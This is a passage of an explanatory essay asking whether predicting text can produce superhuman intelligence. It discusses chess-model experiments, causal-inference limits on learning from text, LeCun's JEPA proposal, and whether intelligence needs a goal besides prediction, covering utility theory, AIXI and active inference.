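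They trained 172 simple classifiers, each to detect one chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy on a given concept varied on average by only about half a percentage point across the ratings. So when Maia-2 predicted that a weak player would overlook a threat, its internal activity usually still contained the information about the threat.

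Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal activity into move probabilities. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They used the correct moves for this retraining, so some of the gain could be new learning in the last layer. But when they amplified internal features linked to the relevant concepts, without retraining that layer, the share still rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

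The actress comparison therefore fits this network well, at least in the positions tested. The experiment shows that a model can predict weak play without losing what it learned from strong play. But it used positions that Maia-2 already solves when it predicts strong players, so it doesn't show that the model can play better than the strongest people in its data.

### Beating the players in the data

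An earlier experiment did produce models that played chess better than anyone they had learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games from the chess site Lichess between players below a maximum rating. The models learned to predict the records one character at a time and were never given a board or a list of the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. A third, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not significantly exceed that rating.

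The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling program favours likely options. At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns to it, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. The models outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, and the best results came at 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues use a proof to show why this matters in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The predictor with the lowest log loss gives each move its average probability across the players. If the program samples from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score.

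Low temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose ten players each find the right move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a blunder unique to that player. The predictor gives 40% to the right move and 6% to each blunder. The program plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1, just like each player, but every time near temperature 0. In the real games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

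Voting removes only the errors that differ between players. If most players make the same mistake, the model will make it too. The researchers suggest that the third model failed to improve because its players' moves were less varied, and they measured less variety in its data for common positions. They also say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

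### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to facts about fictional people and places. They trained language models on text written by simulated experts with different knowledge. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. When experts wrote mostly about their own specialities, a model could get nearly everything right even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts. This second result doesn't require a majority vote across all experts, because those who write about a subject are usually the ones who know it.

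The hardest test used questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, a question might ask for the currency of the country where a person was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew its currency. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used simple word associations. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. The model outperformed every individual expert, although its training data contained both facts it needed. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

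*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) went a little further by removing a whole kind of situation from the training data. The researchers trained chess models on games in which nobody gives check, then tested them on replies to the first check in other games. These models ranked the human player's actual reply first among the legal moves in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

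A stricter test compared the same two moves in pairs of positions, with one move legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The largest model with no checks in its training data preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, while models with ordinary training did so in 93–97%. The models that had never seen a check could therefore handle much of this unfamiliar situation, but they were still predicting human play.

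### Finding a move that nobody plays

A commenter called titotal imagined training a far more advanced GPT on every human chess game but no computer games. He expected it to become brilliant at predicting the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, and still lose badly to Stockfish, an engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. He argued that if the training games state the winner first, a prompt could begin by saying that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then produce superhuman play.

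Shlomi's idea is clever, but it probably helps less than he suggests. Suppose human players with White find a brilliant move in 1% of games and win 90% of those, while in the other 99% they play an ordinary move and win half. Out of 100 games, White wins 50.4 on average, and the brilliant move appears in 0.9 of those wins, or about 1.8%. Even a perfect predictor conditioned on a White win would therefore give the ordinary move a probability of about 98%. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because the predictor then almost never picks the brilliant move.

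Yet the predictor's probabilities show that the move is good, because its probability nearly doubles when the prompt specifies a win for White, while the ordinary move's falls slightly. A program that picked the move with the largest proportional increase would find it. That program would use predictions to select winning moves, which is more than predicting what people do. Developers can also train models directly on winning or on correct answers. For this sort of reason, one reviewer of the 2023 post said the question about pure text predictors was academic by 2024.

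Sutskever later put more emphasis on how poorly models extrapolate. In a second interview with Patel (2025), he said they "generalize dramatically worse than people." According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, to be followed by an age of research. These remarks make his earlier proposal, to extrapolate from ordinary people to an exceptional one, look harder than it did in 2023. They don't contradict the no-ceiling argument, since an objective can reward understanding that training fails to produce.

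## The case that text covers only part of reality

A language model could be superb at predicting text and still know little about things that people don't write down. Critics of text-only training argue that this limits how intelligent such a model can become. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A system is intelligent to the extent that its internal model matches reality.
2. Text is a partial record of reality, which people made for their own purposes.
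3. Training scores a text predictor only against that record.
4. So a text predictor comes to match only a subset of reality.

Intelligence is hard to measure by how closely a model matches reality, because there is no complete list of facts to check the model against. A surveyor could record the position of every grain of sand on a beach and still not know when the tide will come in. People also perceive only part of reality, since their eyes detect a narrow band of light and they can't feel their own cells dividing. The gaps in text therefore limit a model's intelligence only if the missing part matters for something we expect of an intelligent system and the system can't work it out from the rest.

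Text is a partial record of reality. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so a novel may mention a chair that collapses but not the chairs that hold. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words. But text covers some subjects more fully than a child's experience does, because it includes things no individual could experience, such as measurements of distant stars and the medical histories of millions of strangers.

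Pretraining scores a model only on text, but the model can learn about more than the events people described. A model that has learned how friction works from engineering textbooks can apply it to a slope that appears in no document. The part of reality that text covers therefore includes whatever a learner can infer from the text, which may be much more than the text states.

### What a person would say and what will happen

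Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a version of this argument in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). He said that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can only "predict what a person would say." He argued that language models mimic people, who have models of the world, but that mimicking them is not the same as having such a model.

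Suppose most people wrongly believe that a certain knot holds under a heavy load. A model trained on their writing should predict that they will write that it holds, while a climber who tests the knot will find that it doesn't. But people also write accident reports, and to predict those the model has to predict that the knot will slip. Sutton's distinction is clearest for opinions and advice, where the words depend mainly on what the writer believes.

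Sutton also argued that language models have no ground truth. An agent that predicts the result of its own action can compare the prediction with what happens and correct itself. In a conversation, a language model's next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that the model would produce a prediction but wouldn't be surprised if the user said something else, because nothing in it would change.

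This is mostly right about a finished model's weights, which normally stay fixed during a conversation. It is wrong about pretraining, where each prediction is checked against the actual next token, although nothing checks whether the text itself is true. An unexpected reply also changes a finished model's later predictions, because the reply becomes part of its input. Patel made a similar point about models that notice a mistake halfway through a math problem and start again. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that a larger system could learn continually, for example by keeping notes, even if the language model inside it does not.

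Sutton considers having a goal "the essence of intelligence," so he would reject the premise that intelligence is a close match to reality. But he thinks an agent needs a model of what its actions will cause, and says it should learn this model from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. He therefore agrees with the prediction view about how an agent should learn about the world, but disagrees that text is the right thing to predict. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can work out the consequences of assumptions without observing anything new.

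He also points out that a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and that the world is too big for anyone to put all such details into a training set in advance. This problem extends well beyond text, since a model trained on video would also start a job without knowing these details.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional neural networks used in image recognition and led Meta's AI research for 12 years, compares the data that children and language models receive. He told the 2026 RAISE Summit in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*).

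His earlier estimate favoured the child much more. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, set out the calculation:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

The largest models were trained on 10^13 tokens of text, or about 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes per token, so LeCun said the child had seen 50 times more data. In the 2026 version, the figure for text is larger and the figure for the child is about ten times smaller. Assuming one byte per second for each nerve fibre, instead of ten, would give the new figure for the child. The ratio fell from 50 to about 1, and it depends heavily on an assumption about nerve fibres that few listeners could check.

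The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. A camera that films a blank wall for four years produces an enormous amount of data, but there is little to learn from it. LeCun grants that video is highly redundant, but he sees this as an advantage, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs the parts to be related. That is a good reason to think video is useful, but a child born blind receives almost none of those 10^14 bytes and still learns that a dropped bottle falls. The child can touch things, move them and hear what happens, and evolution has prepared the child's brain to learn from this. If a child learns more about objects than a language model does from a similar amount of data, the cause could be the kind of data, the learner, or the chance to act.

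LeCun also points out that there are still no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere without human help, and no machines that can match a house cat. These gaps are real, but they are weak evidence about the limits of text in particular. Self-driving cars learn from cameras and other sensors, so a lack of visual data can't be the whole explanation for their limits.

### Predicting an abstract state

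LeCun doesn't propose to predict video the way language models predict text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view. A model that has to produce one image tends to average the possibilities into a blur.

Suppose, for example, that a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and training penalises the squared error. A guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, because it is right half the time and off by 1 the other half. A guess of 0.5, which is grey, always has a squared error of 0.25. So the model learns to predict grey, even though the pixel is always black or white.

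LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers representing the scene. Another predicts the numbers for a later observation, and can also take an action as input. The system can therefore predict that a dropped bottle will hit the floor without predicting the position of every droplet. Training has to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same numbers, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

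LeCun has founded a company, AMI, to develop such models, reportedly with $1 billion of initial funding. He told the summit that AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. He considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence.

His approach is closer to next-token prediction than it seems. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that a common form of the next-token loss is itself a kind of JEPA. The model learns to match the beginning of a text with its continuation, and because probabilities must sum to 1, it can't score every continuation equally highly. But the beginning and the continuation have the same author, so they share a style as well as a subject. The paper argues that a next-token predictor will therefore use some of its capacity on style, and that its representations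 will match those of vision models less well than a well-designed JEPA's would. It calls this argument heuristic, since its theorem doesn't strictly cover language models.

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), a draft opinion paper, describes several methods between the two approaches. A model can predict several future tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. All three methods can use ordinary internet text. Only the last step, to a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions, needs data that record an observation, an action and the next observation. Dubois estimates that about 10^9 such samples are available, compared with 10^13 tokens of text. LeCun's programme thus combines two separate changes, and one of them, predicting states instead of tokens, can be done with text.

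The other change may matter more, because we usually can't tell from video alone what a different action would have caused. The dashboard camera, for example, never recorded the pedals.

### Different worlds with the same text

Suppose half the people in a town take vitamins, and 80% of those who do are healthy, compared with 40% of those who don't. The vitamins might cause the difference, or they might do nothing and the difference might come from wealth, because rich people buy vitamins and are healthy for other reasons. If everyone started taking vitamins, 80% of the town would be healthy in the first case, while in the second the figure would stay at 60%, the average of the two groups.

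If people in both worlds write down only who takes vitamins and who is healthy, they will produce the same documents with the same frequencies. A text predictor will get the same log loss in both worlds, and more documents of this kind won't help it tell them apart. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(healthy | vitamins) is 0.8 in both worlds, but P(healthy | do(vitamins)) is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value instead of just observing it.

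Pearl distinguished three kinds of causal question, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Seeing concerns which things are associated, doing concerns the results of interventions, and imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem shows that for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the answers to questions about doing or imagining.

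*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that observations never determine the results of all interventions *without assumptions*, but some assumptions are well justified, so causal knowledge is still possible. If we know that a doctor decided who got vitamins by flipping a coin, wealth can't explain the difference between the groups. A learner that prefers simple explanations, like Solomonoff's predictor, also has an assumption built in. It will favour the simpler of the two worlds, but that one might be wrong, and more observations of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

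*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal systems with n variables in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². Infinite observational data would not close this gap. The paper concludes that predictive training on observations alone does not necessarily teach a system what interventions do, although it proves this only for worst-case families. The gap may be smaller in real systems, and a corpus of human writing contains more than observations.

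### When the text is enough

Text can leave undetermined both causes and the circumstances in which someone wrote a sentence. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on facts, events, intentions and beliefs that may not appear in the preceding words. A text predictor can learn only an average over these circumstances, and only if its corpus is representative and language is stable enough for past frequencies to be a guide. These are strong assumptions about something as mixed as the internet.

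The average is useful when the preceding text contains nearly all the information about the circumstances that bears on what comes next. In symbols, the following quantity must be small:

I(next token; circumstances | text) = H(next token | text) − H(next token | text, circumstances)

One measure of what text leaves out is the average number of bits that a perfect predictor would save on the next token by knowing the circumstances as well as the text. After "The capital of France is", the saving is close to zero. But if someone writes "I opened the box and found a", and the box held one of eight equally likely objects, each with a one-token name, a model that has only the text loses 3 bits on the next token, while someone who saw into the box loses none. More training wouldn't help, because no other document mentions this box.

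Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, apply similar reasoning to what a speaker means. With M for the meaning, U for the words and C for the context, the uncertainty that the words leave splits in two:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. Cheng and Cotterell use the total to derive a limit on how often any method can recover the right meaning from the words alone, no matter how much text it has learned from.

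They tested the limit on lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns each speaker meant, and speakers had dropped the pronoun in about 20% of some 905,000 lines. The calculated limit was about 93% accuracy, which corresponds to only about 0.6 bits of uncertainty per line. A simple rule that uses the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" got 85%. None of the six language models tested, with 2 to 14 billion weights, did much better than the rule. Three of them had also been trained on images, but that training gave no information about who was in the room when someone spoke a particular line.

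In a second test, people had described one of three colour chips to a partner who could see all three. They said just enough, such as "darkish red", for the partner to pick the right chip. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that no method using these phrases alone could guess a colour within a fixed distance of the right one more than 70% of the time.

These limits apply to short utterances taken without context. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, which language models usually receive as input. A full script would often show who is talking to whom. The result explains why a model with excellent general knowledge of the world can still fail to understand a particular remark, but it doesn't limit what a model can learn from a large body of text.

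*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) treats text as the product of hidden concepts and examines whether next-token prediction can recover them. Even in theory, the analysis requires assumptions about how the concepts relate to the tokens, and it aims only to narrow the concepts down to a class of equivalent descriptions.

### Reading about experiments

Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of its data can't get beyond the level of seeing, whatever objective it uses. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a passive learner isn't limited to learning from observations. The results of an experiment are still experimental results when someone reads about them. If one of the town's documents reports that a doctor assigned vitamins by coin flip and found 60% of both groups healthy,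 a reader can rule out the world in which the vitamins work. Language models learn from a huge number of scientific papers, repair guides and accounts of people fixing their code.

Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a system could learn how to experiment by imitating someone who does it well. They simulated systems of five variables, with new causal links in each round. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used what it found to make a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from a record of these rounds, without running any experiments itself.

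The training record contained no system in which D affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the network could act for itself and faced systems in which E depended mainly on D. It ran the experiments, found the link, and used it to raise E almost as well as possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of correlation-based rules. In a harder version with ten variables, five of which mattered in any round, it learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

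The network had learned a procedure for finding causes that worked even on a cause that never appeared in its data. This is evidence against the claim, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to earlier researchers, that passively trained models can only repeat causal facts from their data.

They ran a related test on Chinchilla, the language model from the compression experiments. It read four worked examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture determines the reward. Only two of these features mattered in the examples. The model could still solve rounds in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

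These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the expert's record was full of interventions and the network had to make its own at test time, when observing was not enough. If nobody has ever tested whether a certain vitamin works, a text predictor may have no way to determine the answer, but it may have learned how to run a trial and could get the answer that way if someone let it. It is less clear whether this would work outside small simulated systems. Lampinen and colleagues note that real causal structures are far more complicated, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training.

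### Images, tools and a wider definition

Many current systems, including OpenAI's Astra, also learn from images, audio and video. Images fill in some of what writers leave out. For example, chairs that don't break appear in the background of photographs even though nobody mentions them. But people still choose what to photograph or film, and footage that shows only who takes vitamins and who looks healthy doesn't establish whether the vitamins improve health.

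Tools go further because they can show a model the results of its own actions, which its training text may not cover. When a model writes and runs a program, it gets back an output or an error message that doesn't depend on what a person would say. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* treats document retrieval and tools as ways to supply the circumstances that the text lacks. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel replied to Sutton that learning to imitate people can obviously help models learn from ground truth.

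Dubois argues that the contrast between language models and world models is mistaken. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for what each action does to each state. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is adding a token, and the result is the longer text. That makes language models a special case of world models, with unusually narrow states and actions.

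Meeting this definition shows little, because a program that adds tokens at random would also meet it. Dubois acknowledges that the rule for what happens next is trivial and that all the content is in the choice of token. If the only states are pieces of text, he has also partly conceded the point made by critics such as LeCun, because the rule describes how adding a word changes a document but not what happens when someone drops a bottle. His better argument is that text is only the model's interface and that its internal activity may represent the bottle too, just as researchers have found that a model trained only on the moves of a board game represents the board.

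## Whether prediction needs a goal beside it

A system could predict exactly how a falling bottle will break and still have no reason to catch it. Many researchers think intelligence includes having such a reason, or at least being able to act on one. Others reply that wanting something is itself a kind of prediction, so prediction needs no separate goal.

### The same forecast, two decisions

Ruth and Omar are about to leave home, and both know that the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella causes each of them 1 unit of annoyance. Getting wet causes Ruth 5 units and Omar 2. Without an umbrella, Ruth's expected annoyance is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so she takes it. Omar's is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so he leaves his at home. Ruth should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2, and Omar only when it is above 0.5. They can't get these thresholds from the weather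 forecast.

Two people who would both rather carry an umbrella than get wet may still disagree about whether to take one when the forecast is uncertain. If they knew for certain each morning whether it would rain, both would carry umbrellas on wet days and neither would on dry days. But a child who loves getting wet would leave the umbrella behind however good the forecast was. Accurate prediction can therefore remove disagreements about which risks to take, but not about which outcome is better.

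Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, call the destination of steering a "giant, complicated free parameter", meaning that skill at steering doesn't determine where to go. They contrast this with a model that predicts the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any method that works well will lead the model to expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid. If the model makes a mistake, more data and computing power may fix it. But if a system is steering towards the wrong destination, more skill will only make it get there more reliably.

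### What the utility theorem requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for describing choices with a utility function in the 1940s. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
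- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same, and likewise for any other percentage above zero.

If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function u such that it prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

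Σ L(x) u(x) > Σ M(x) u(x)

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the lotteries give to outcome x. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 10 changes nothing. Ruth's threshold illustrates continuity. At a 0.2 chance of rain, she is indifferent between carrying an umbrella and taking the risk, and anyone who knows this can work out that she minds getting wet five times as much as carrying the umbrella.

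Agents that violate the conditions can waste resources. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original item and three pennies fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they must be sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, he either wasted energy by jumping or is missing an opportunity by refusing. He would do better not to let his failure to reach the grapes change his belief about how they taste.

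Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. Savage's theorem is closer to the version Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Neither theorem proves that an intelligent system must want something. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Their theorem also rules out less behaviour than it may seem to, because any sequence of actions maximises a utility function that ranks that exact sequence first. It does show that probabilities alone don't fully describe a system with consistent preferences.

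### Intelligence as the ability to earn reward

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, which Tjøstheim and Stephens criticised, into a formula. They concede that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense. But its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences, so their definition requires a goal.

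Telling an agent its goal in words would require it to understand language. Legg and Hutter instead have the environment send a reward with each observation, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. Its intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over the computable environments μ

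Here π is the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, as simpler explanations do in Solomonoff induction. For example, a 10-bit environment has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. A specialist that earns all the reward in the 13-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score lower than an agent that earns a fifth of the reward in the 10-bit one.

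Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very little intelligence by this measure. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

Prediction often helps an agent earn reward. "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" gives the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent gets a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time, and it should change its guess if it notices that the coins are biased. But the paper also describes a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent there could predict almost nothing and still get a perfect score.

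The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning:

1. AIXI gives each computable environment a starting weight according to its simplicity.
2. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them best.
3. It uses the weighted mixture to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each possible course of action.
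4. It takes the action with the greatest expected total reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because its predictions, like Solomonoff's, are incomputable. Its first three steps are prediction, and the goal enters only in the fourth, which treats reward as something to increase. If we changed "greatest" to "smallest" in that step, the agent would predict and plan equally well but avoid reward. It would get the lowest possible score, below that of an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter allow for such cases when they call the random agent the least intelligent "among those that are not actively trying to perform badly."

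The formula therefore measures only how well an agent pursues its assigned goal. Yudkowsky and Soares use pizza to make a similar point. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, so we can't judge how competently either of them ordered until we know what they like.

Some critics reject other parts of the theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, to justify the weights. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) doubts that either prediction or reward would describe minds far beyond ours. He suggests that such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, and that maximising reward might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. He admits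 that this is speculation, and it gives us no alternative measure to use now.

### Could reward be enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the strongest claim for putting goals first. They hypothesised that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible needs perception to recognise good nuts, planning to decide where to hide them and memory to find them again. It may also need social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. On this view, an agent learns to predict because prediction helps it earn reward.

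The hypothesis explains why a single goal might call for many different abilities, but not how much experience an agent would need to acquire them. Suppose a squirrel could learn only from whether each search produced a nut. It would get at most one bit of information per search, while its eyes took in far more every second. A squirrel that also learned to predict what it would see could use all of this information. Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, said much the same in his interview with Patel. Agents may therefore learn for the sake of reward but acquire most of their knowledge through prediction.

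*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) adds a goal to prediction, defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction." Chen calls the second part gainability, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be. Chen imagines two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence were only prediction, the two would be equally intelligent, and weather-forecasting software would be intelligent too. Chen admits that the two-part definition is less simple than one based on prediction alone.

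The umbrella example is not very convincing, because Omar also leaves his umbrella at home and isn't making a mistake. We can't tell whether someone has failed to benefit from a forecast without knowing what they care about. Chen accepts that judgements of intelligence are partly subjective in this way.

Suppose two people correctly predict a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune renting them out when demand is high. They made the same prediction, and presumably both would have liked the fortune, but only the second thought of reserving the presses.

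As this example shows, a program can predict the result of every available action and take the best one only if somebody has listed the actions. That is easy in chess, where a typical position has a few dozen legal moves, but nobody can list every possible business plan. An agent therefore needs a way to search for good options as well as a predictor and a goal. The predictor could help with the search by predicting what an inventive trader would try. Unlike the choice of goal, skill at searching is useful whatever the agent wants.

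Chen also concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use don't count as intelligent, partly because they lack gainability. That seems hasty, because the K2 Team's training on long tasks, for instance, rewards a model for finding and choosing useful actions. The benefits go to users rather than the model, but Chen's definition allows for actions that benefit others.

### Preferences written as predictions

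The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, which describes an agent's preferences as expectations about what it will observe. The agent acts to make those expectations come true. We could describe a thermostat set to 20°C as expecting the room to be 20°C. When the room is at 17°C, it turns on the heating instead of changing its expectation.

An active inference agent chooses policies with low expected free energy. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a formula that, in simplified notation, is

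G(π) = −E[D(q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π))] − E[ln p_C(o)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the agent will observe, and q is the agent's forecast if it follows policy π. The distribution p_C gives high probability to observations that the agent prefers. The first expectation is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The second is high when the policy is likely to lead to preferred observations. Both have a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks information and preferred observations.

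*Mind Dreamer* (2026) shows how both terms come from one expression, the expected value of ln q(s|π) − ln p(s, o). Writing p(s, o) as p(s|o) × p(o) splits the second logarithm into ln p(s|o) and ln p(o). The first combines with ln q(s|π) to give the information gain term, and the second gives the preference term.

We can convert Ruth's and Omar's costs into preferred probabilities by making each probability proportional to e^(−cost). Ruth and Omar both still forecast a 0.3 chance of rain.

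| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred probability of staying dry without an umbrella | 0.727 | 0.665 |
| Preferred probability of carrying an umbrella | 0.268 | 0.245 |
| Preferred probability of getting wet | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| Expected log preference if they take the umbrella | −1.32 | −1.41 |
| Expected log preference if they leave it | −1.82 | −1.01 |

If Ruth and Omar will learn whether it rained whichever option they choose, the information gain is the same for both options, so only the preference term affects the choice. Ruth takes her umbrella and Omar leaves his, as before. Her two options differ by 0.5 and his by 0.4, as their expected costs did. The same translation works for any utility function over a finite list of outcomes, because it makes the log of each outcome's preferred probability equal to its utility plus a constant.

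The information term can change the decision. Suppose Ruth can find out whether it rained only by going out without an umbrella. Leaving it at home then has an information gain of 0.61 nats, so G is 1.82 − 0.61 = 1.21, compared with 1.32 for taking it. She therefore leaves the umbrella behind and risks getting wet, even if she has no use for the information. An agent that maximises the utility of these outcomes would seek information only if it might improve a later decision. Doubling the penalty for every outcome would make Ruth take the umbrella again, but it would not change the utility maximiser's choice.

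Active inference therefore adds curiosity to the usual theory of choice. But it is doubtful that this curiosity follows from minimising prediction error. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) shows that expected free energy isn't simply the free energy used in perception extended into the future. It derives a more natural extension, which has no information-seeking term, and traces that term to the non-standard definition of expected free energy.

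### The dark room problem

Critics of active inference ask why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since every observation would be easy to predict. The agent could even predict that it would eventually starve.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A human's model in effect predicts being warm, fed and active, so going hungry for a long time in a dark room would be very surprising. Permanent darkness would not surprise an animal adapted to caves. The information term gives an agent another reason to leave, since it has little left to learn in a room it knows well.

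This reply explains why people don't sit in dark rooms, but it uses "expect" in two senses. Someone locked in such a room for three days will forecast hunger with near certainty and be right. Their body still "expects" food in the other sense. The formula represents the two senses with separate distributions, q for the forecast and p_C for the preference. Experience should correct q, and log loss measures how well it does so. If experience corrected p_C in the same way, someone hungry for a month would come to prefer hunger.

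### Whether the free parameter has gone

Two works on active inference come close to saying that p_C is a utility function. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) calls the preference term an expected utility and says that systems which minimise free energy "come equipped with prior preferences." *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes the same term as the log likelihood of outcomes under a preferred distribution, "or rewards." Ruth and Omar agree about the weather but have different p_C, just as they had different costs before, so active inference seems to have kept the free parameter and renamed it.

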